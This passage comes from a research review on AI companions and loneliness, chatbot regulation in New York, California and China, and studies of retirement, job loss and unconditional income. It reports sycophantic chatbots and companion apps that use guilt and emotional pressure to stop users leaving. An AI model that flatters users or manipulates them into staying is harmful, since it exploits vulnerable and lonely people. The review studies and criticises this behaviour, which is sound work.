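| Feeling of social support | +0.10 |
| Daily working time | −0.05 (could be chance) |

This is the most direct evidence that AI displaces company, and it suggests that an assistant can do so without acting as a friend. But only about 8% of the group that gave up AI for two weeks mentioned turning to people instead, such as by asking relatives for recipes or discussing ideas with colleagues. When asked how their social lives had changed, 42% described an improvement and another 42% described little or no change.

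The effects are small. If people's loneliness scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.10 would move an average person past about 4% of the others. Emotional state and general well-being didn't measurably improve.

Participants also knew what they had given up, and those who stayed off AI for two weeks earned an $80 bonus. This may have encouraged them to look for benefits. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. If those who left the one-day group were busy people with plenty of friends, those who remained would seem lonelier, on average, than the full group. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for dropout, but they could adjust only for differences they had measured.

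Giving up an AI assistant can also have effects of its own, since a person who loses one for two weeks may phone friends more than someone who never had one. Two weeks after the ban ended, the two-week group said they were using AI less than the others, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference. If their use had returned to normal, something other than continued lower use must explain the lasting fall in loneliness, perhaps friendships they had revived.

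### Agreeable and affectionate AI

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which the user might be about to do something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

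In the trial, people who used the sycophantic AI became almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They spent just as much time with other people, but seem to have found their company less satisfying. They rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral AI.

That difference could mean that flattery makes friends seem disappointing, or that talking to a neutral AI makes people appreciate their friends more. The group without AI can't help settle this, because its members filled in surveys only at the beginning and end, while the other participants rated their social satisfaction during the trial. The researchers had also labelled this measure exploratory before they began. The result is still worth taking seriously, because earlier experiments found that sycophantic advice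 made people less willing to repair a quarrel.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that varied how much an AI acted as though it wanted a relationship. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal activity to make five versions, from cold and formal to very affectionate. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of these versions every weekday. Some discussed personal matters and others politics.

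Warmer versions of the AI made people more attached. These people's distress at the end of conversations was about six points higher on a 100-point scale than that of people who had the colder versions, and they expressed more interest in future AI companionship. But warmth had no clear effect on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection. The estimated improvement was 0.04 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.06 either way, so a month of affectionate AI probably did little harm or good to the average person's social health.

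At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions, but after 20 sessions the difference was only four points. About 23% of participants showed a pattern that the researchers associate with dependency, in which they became more upset at parting from the AI while liking it less. Talking to the warm versions raised this share by about one person in 23. These results are a reason to distrust satisfaction ratings from a single conversation, though the pattern is not a diagnosis of addiction.

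### A year of companion use

Studies of ordinary users cover more time but can't establish cause as well. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. When they measured loneliness with one question about emotional isolation, increased use of chatbots for company predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict a loss of connection. The broader measure deserves more weight because a single question is noisy.

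For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, people who were more involved with chatbots spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. This is consistent with chatbots replacing human company, but the researchers measured chatbot use and in-person contact in the same survey, so people may instead have turned to chatbots after losing touch with friends.

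Users with few friends may be most at risk. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being. The early internet studies found a similar pattern among people with little support. If the pattern holds for chatbots too, an average effect near zero could hide a benefit for sociable people and harm for isolated ones.

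### Company that asks for nothing

Friends want to talk about their own bad days, get upset when someone forgets a birthday, and sometimes need a lift to hospital. Dealing with these demands gives people practice in compromising and repairing relationships, and lets them feel needed. An AI companion that is always patient and never needs a favour gives them none of that practice. Vallor's argument about moral skill and Rousse's about caring both imply that people could slowly get worse at friendship without it.

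Five minutes a day with a chatbot probably won't have this effect on anyone with a family and a job. The worry is stronger for a teenager who hasn't yet learned these skills, or for an adult with almost no other company. None of the trials above tested whether users became worse at compromise. The closest evidence is another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which people who had just talked to a sycophantic AI expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend or relative understand them (*d* = 0.18).

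Some AI companions do appear to ask things of their users. Fang and colleagues cite research on Replika users who came to believe that the chatbot had needs and emotions they had to attend to. This belief might make a user feel needed, but her effort helps nobody, and the belief gives her a reason to feel guilty about leaving.

In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue that companion services exploit loneliness and turn intimacy into a product. A company funded by advertising earns more when people stay longer. One that charges a flat monthly fee may lose money on each extra hour of conversation, but it still gains if customers feel too attached to cancel. Neither company profits when a user makes friends and no longer needs the service.

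According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas and colleagues audited six major companion apps and found that five used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave. The apps made users feel guilty, hinted that users would miss out on something, or described a character physically holding them back. In an experiment with members of the general public, these messages significantly increased engagement, but people stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. A developer who measured only the extra messages would therefore count angry replies as a success.

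The sixth app managed without such tactics, so they are a design choice and not an unavoidable part of AI companionship.

### Help with human relationships

AI can also give people practice at handling conflict, which an undemanding companion doesn't. In a 2024 study called *Rehearsal*, Shaikh and colleagues built a system that plays the other side of an argument and suggests how different replies might change its course. Forty people trained with either the system or written material on conflict resolution. In a later argument without AI, those who had used the system made about two-thirds fewer replies that escalated the conflict. But the researchers staged the argument, so the study doesn't show whether anyone got on better with a spouse or colleague.

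Koegel and colleagues (2025) tested Noora, a chatbot that helps autistic people practise empathetic replies. Users respond to a remark that someone might make, and Noora gives feedback. In a randomised trial with 30 autistic teenagers and adults, those who used Noora for four weeks improved more than those on a waiting list, including in conversation with a person. The trial was small, and the researchers tested particular kinds of reply, not whether participants made or kept friends. Autistic people may also reasonably object to a system that trains only them to adapt, since misunderstandings usually involve both people.

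AI can also help people who offer support. Ashish Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested an assistant called Hailey with 300 volunteers from TalkLife, an online peer-support network. Hailey suggested changes to the volunteers' draft replies to people in distress. Replies written with it scored about 20% higher for empathy, and the gain was nearly 39% among volunteers who said they found such replies difficult. For safety, the researchers didn't send these replies to anyone in distress, so they couldn't measure whether anyone felt better or kept talking to the volunteer. They also didn't test how well the volunteers wrote once they no longer had Hailey.

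Argyle and colleagues (2023) paired people who disagreed about gun control and gave some of them AI suggestions for rephrasing their messages more politely or showing that they had understood their partner. The partners of people who got suggestions rated the conversation more highly. But the participants were strangers who talked once, so the study doesn't show whether such suggestions would help friendships, which depend on what people do for each other over years.

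A chatbot's advice to see a friend may not be enough to make its user less lonely. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, about 15% of ChatGPT's messages to the text group suggested a social activity with other people, a higher rate than in either voice group, yet the text group ended up no less lonely than the others. Pairing people directly, as Li did with the students, has better evidence so far.

### Laws on companion chatbots

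New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Companies must tell users that they aren't talking to a person at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. They must also have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring users to crisis services. The state can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

California's law followed in January 2026. It requires companies to disclose that a companion is AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to publish their procedure for dealing with suicidal users. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours to take a break, and take steps to prevent the chatbot from showing them sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue. Legislators dropped a proposed ban on unpredictable rewards that keep people using an app, so the law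 does little about designs that prolong use.

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The government's December 2025 draft went further than either American law. Under the draft, companies were not to make replacing social contact or encouraging dependence a design goal, or to obstruct users who wanted to leave. They were also to show a reminder after two hours of continuous use and intervene when a user showed signs of dependence.

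No published study appears to show whether any of these laws has made users less lonely or led them to spend more time with other people. In July 2027, California will start collecting annual reports from companies on crisis referrals and suicide prevention, but not on users' friendships.

The timed reminders will probably reach few ordinary users. Even the heaviest user in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged less than 28 minutes a day, far below the two or three hours that trigger a reminder. The reminders may reach some of the people who depend most on companions, but many of those people already know they are talking to a machine. A ban on manipulative farewells would be easier to enforce, because an inspector could try to leave each app and record what happened.

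These laws also mainly target chatbots that act like friends, but Zhao and colleagues found signs that chatbots were replacing human contact among people who mostly wanted help with practical tasks. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe has no more reason to ask their mother instead after reading a notice that it isn't human.

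## What happens to people who no longer need to work

No society has yet left most of its work to machines, but there is partial evidence about life after work from people without jobs, such as retirees and the unemployed, and from people who could afford to work less, such as lottery winners and recipients of unconditional cash. Simply comparing them with workers would be misleading, because illness makes people retire early and depression makes it harder to keep a job. The most useful studies follow people who stopped working, or received money, for reasons that had little to do with their health or character.

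### Retirement and memory

*Mental Retirement* (Rohwedder and Willis, 2010) compared the memory of people aged 60 to 64 in the United States, England and 11 other European countries. Interviewers read out ten nouns and asked people to repeat as many as they could, immediately and again about five minutes later. The average score was just under 10 out of 20.

People may retire because their memory is failing, so Rohwedder and Willis used the age at which each country lets people draw a pension. Governments don't base that age on their citizens' memory, so if memory is worse where people can retire earlier, retirement is a plausible cause.

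In a country where everyone aged 60 to 64 can draw an early pension, the trend across the 13 countries predicts that the share of people without paid work will be 52 percentage points higher than in a country where nobody that age can. It also predicts that the average memory score will be 3.6 words lower. If early pensions affect memory only by getting people to stop working, the whole difference in scores must come from the extra 52% who have stopped, so they have lost an average of 3.6 ÷ 0.52, or about 6.9 words each. The same calculation with the age for a full pension gives 4.8 words. Rohwedder and Willis used both ages for their main estimate of 4.7 words.

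That loss would be almost 1.5 times the typical spread of scores. Rohwedder and Willis themselves cite figures showing that people lose only about 0.8 of the typical spread in memory and reasoning between the ages of 20 and 60, so early retirement would do more damage than forty years of ageing.

Rohwedder and Willis reply that their estimate covers many years. It includes any decline since people stopped working, and perhaps some from before, because a 50-year-old who expects to retire at 57 has little reason to keep learning on the job. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar when people believe AI will soon take over a skill.

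But *Mental retirement and schooling* (Bingley and Martinello, 2013) found that countries with different pension ages also differed in how long people had spent at school, which affects memory in old age. It concludes that schooling explains a large part of the apparent harm from retirement.

In the unpublished paper *Examining the Effect of Retirement on Cognitive Performance*, Divényi (2020) repeated the original analysis with the European data and found a loss of 1.0 times the typical spread. The loss halved when he used a different version of the pension rules. He then compared changes in the same people's scores over time, which removed the influence of fixed differences between countries, such as schooling. With this method, the loss shrank to about 0.02 of the typical spread per year, or less than one word after ten years of retirement.

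The most recent large study, *Heterogeneity in the association between retirement and cognitive function*, suggests the opposite. Sato, Noguchi and Inoue (2025) analysed 7,432 people in 19 countries who all had jobs at the start. They also used pension ages and the 20-point word test, but they took account of each person's earlier score and tested memory at least two years after recording who had retired. They estimate that retirement improved scores by 1.35 words (95% interval 0.3 to 2.4). When they compared retired people with workers without using pension ages, they found no difference, perhaps because people in poor health retire sooner, which hides the benefit.

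Professionals and office clerks tended to gain more from retirement than manual workers did. This fits poorly with the theory that work keeps the mind fit, since professionals presumably give up the most mentally demanding work. Sato and colleagues suggest that retirement helps by relieving stress and leaving more time for sleep and exercise.

Other evidence is also mixed:

- Mosca and Wright (2016), in *Use It or Lose It*, found that older Irish women who had left work longer ago scored slightly worse on mental tests, but the link was tiny compared with that of age or education.
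- *Retirement as risk or relief?* reports that memory and reasoning improved in people who retired at 61 and declined in those who retired at 69. The late retirers may have stopped because they were already declining.
- In rural South Africa, some men could draw a pension up to five years earlier than others because of their date of birth. *Effects of pension eligibility expansion on men's memory decline and dementia probability* found slower memory decline among them. The money may have helped more than any change in work.

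Retirement probably does little harm to the average person's memory and may do some good. These studies provide much less evidence about skills, since a retired electrician could forget how to wire a house and still recall as many nouns as ever on a memory test.

### Losing a job

In *Marienthal* (1933), Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel described an Austrian village whose factory had closed. According to the University of Graz's *The Marienthal Study*, about half of the workers were unemployed when the researchers arrived in late 1931, and about three-quarters of families felt the effects.

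The villagers had far more free time than before but did less with it. According to Oeser's summary, 88 of 100 men carried no watch, and families were unpunctual even for meals. People read few books or newspapers, and the political and debating clubs disappeared. Jahoda and colleagues concluded that long unemployment makes people apathetic, so they stop using even the few opportunities they have left.

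A factory closure is a fairly good natural experiment, because good and bad workers lose their jobs together. But the Marienthal study had no comparison village, and the villagers were also very poor, so their apathy could have come from poverty, having nothing to do, or both.

Later researchers separated these causes by following the same people in and out of work. Winkelmann and Winkelmann (1998) followed German men and found that losing a job reduced their life satisfaction by much more than the lost income could explain.

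### Getting money instead

Lottery winners gain money without losing a job. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) surveyed Swedish players 5 to 22 years after a major draw and compared winners of large prizes with similar players who hadn't won one, so the groups differed mostly by luck.

The winners were more satisfied with their lives for over a decade, and the effect showed no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller. Winners seem to have been more satisfied with life largely because they were more satisfied with their finances.

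Lottery winners are weak evidence about life without work, because most of them keep working. Cesarini and colleagues (2017) found that Swedish winners cut their earnings only modestly.

The OpenResearch trial gave people a smaller windfall, in monthly payments. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) studied 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois, whose household income averaged about $29,900. A randomly chosen 1,000 received $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. The other 2,000 received $50 a month, which helped keep them in the study.

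| Outcome | Effect of the larger payments |
|---|---|
| Working hours | 1.4 fewer a week |
| Share of people in work | 3.9 percentage points lower |
| Own income, not counting the payments | About $1,800 a year lower |
| Satisfaction and mood | Better in the first year, no clear difference afterwards |

Participants also used a phone app to keep a 24-hour diary on one random weekday and one random weekend day each month. They used most of the freed time for leisure, and some for travel and managing their money. They didn't spend noticeably more time on childcare, exercise or improving themselves. More of them said they intended to start a business, but the number who started one didn't clearly rise.

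This result is disappointing for anyone who hopes that people freed from work will study or look after each other. But 1.4 hours a week is only 12 minutes a day, too little to train as a nurse or write a novel. The payments also had a known end date, so giving up a job would have been risky.

Vivalt and colleagues suggest that satisfaction may have faded because people got used to having more money. The Swedish winners apparently didn't, perhaps because a large prize can provide security for life, whereas people in the trial spent nearly all of each payment and knew the payments would stop. The trial's first year also fell during the pandemic, when extra cash may have been especially welcome.

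### What people lose with a job

Jahoda later argued that a job, besides paying people, fills their day, brings them into contact with others outside their family, and gives them a recognised position and a part in some shared purpose. The groups in these studies differed in which of these benefits they lost.

| Group | Income | Status | Daily routine and contact at work | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
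| Unemployed in Marienthal | Fell sharply | Lost | Lost | None |
| People who retire at pension age | Usually falls | Mostly kept | Lost | Some, and years of warning |
| Lottery winners | Rises | Kept | Mostly kept | Free to stay or leave |
| People in the cash trial | Rises for three years | Kept | Mostly kept | Free to stay or leave |

Retired people are the most informative group here because, like the unemployed, they lose their working routine and usually some income. *Retirement timing, living arrangements and mental health* found that European retirees had slightly fewer symptoms of depression, by about 0.26 points on a 12-point scale. This suggests that those losses alone aren't enough to make people miserable. The analysis used official retirement ages, much as the memory studies did. It also tested a made-up retirement age seven years earlier and found no improvement, which makes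 it less likely that people simply become more cheerful as they get older.

Status and choice seem to matter a great deal. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) tested the role of status with German data on unemployed people who reached retirement. These people had no job before or after, so their daily lives hardly changed, but their life satisfaction rose once they could call themselves retired. People who retired straight from a job showed no change in satisfaction on average. Unemployment apparently hurts partly because other people expect the unemployed to be working.

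Activity matters too, at least for people with little else to do. Hussam and colleagues (2022) ran a trial with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, most of whom had no chance of regular work. Some got neither a job nor regular payments, some got weekly cash, and some got about the same amount for doing a simple job for two months. The job improved psychological well-being much more than the cash did, and about two-thirds of the workers were willing to keep working for a while without pay. It was mainly men who benefited. Men and women also differed in Marienthal, where the women had lost their wages but still had a household to run, and kept to a timetable better than the men.

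The refugee trial can't show whether routine, company or feeling useful helped most, because the job provided all of them at once. No study has separated all five things a job provides. Still, the evidence is fairly consistent with the idea that money mainly protects people from worry, while their mood depends more on having something to do and not feeling ashamed of how they live. A lottery winner or a pensioner with an allotment and grandchildren can have both without a job, whereas an unemployed man in Marienthal had neither.

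### How far this applies to a life provided by machines

Everyone in these studies lived among people who still worked. If nobody had a job, being without one would carry no shame, so people might fare better than the unemployed in Marienthal did. But people who had never been needed couldn't feel, as pensioners can, that they had earned their rest after forty years of work, so they might fare worse than pensioners do.

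The people in these studies had also grown up expecting to work. They had learned to read, plan and cooperate before they stopped working, so their lives can't show what would happen to children who saw no reason to learn. Rohwedder and Willis's idea that people stop learning as retirement approaches is relevant, but they couldn't separate that effect from the effect of retirement itself. The studies provide some evidence against a rapid loss of basic mental abilities, but almost none about never-skilling.

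We also learn little about companionship from these studies. In the cash trial, people didn't clearly spend more or less time with friends, with children or alone. The people in these studies had no machine to replace their friends or hobbies, so a pensioner who lost her colleagues usually had to find other people to talk to, and a bored man had to find a hobby. Danaher hopes that people without work would put their effort into games and other pursuits, but someone with endless entertainment and a companion chatbot that is always available would have less need to look for such pursuits.

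The evidence on agency is about how people feel. In *Taking Back Control?*, Clark and Zhu (2023) used changes in Australia's pension age to show that retirement gives people a greater sense of control over their lives. That is a real benefit, and it makes sense that people feel freer without a boss. But people can feel in control without being in control, as the passengers on the *Axiom* could have when robots brought them whatever they asked for. Australia's government also still depends on workers, so the study can't test Kulveit and colleagues' fear about states that no longer need them.
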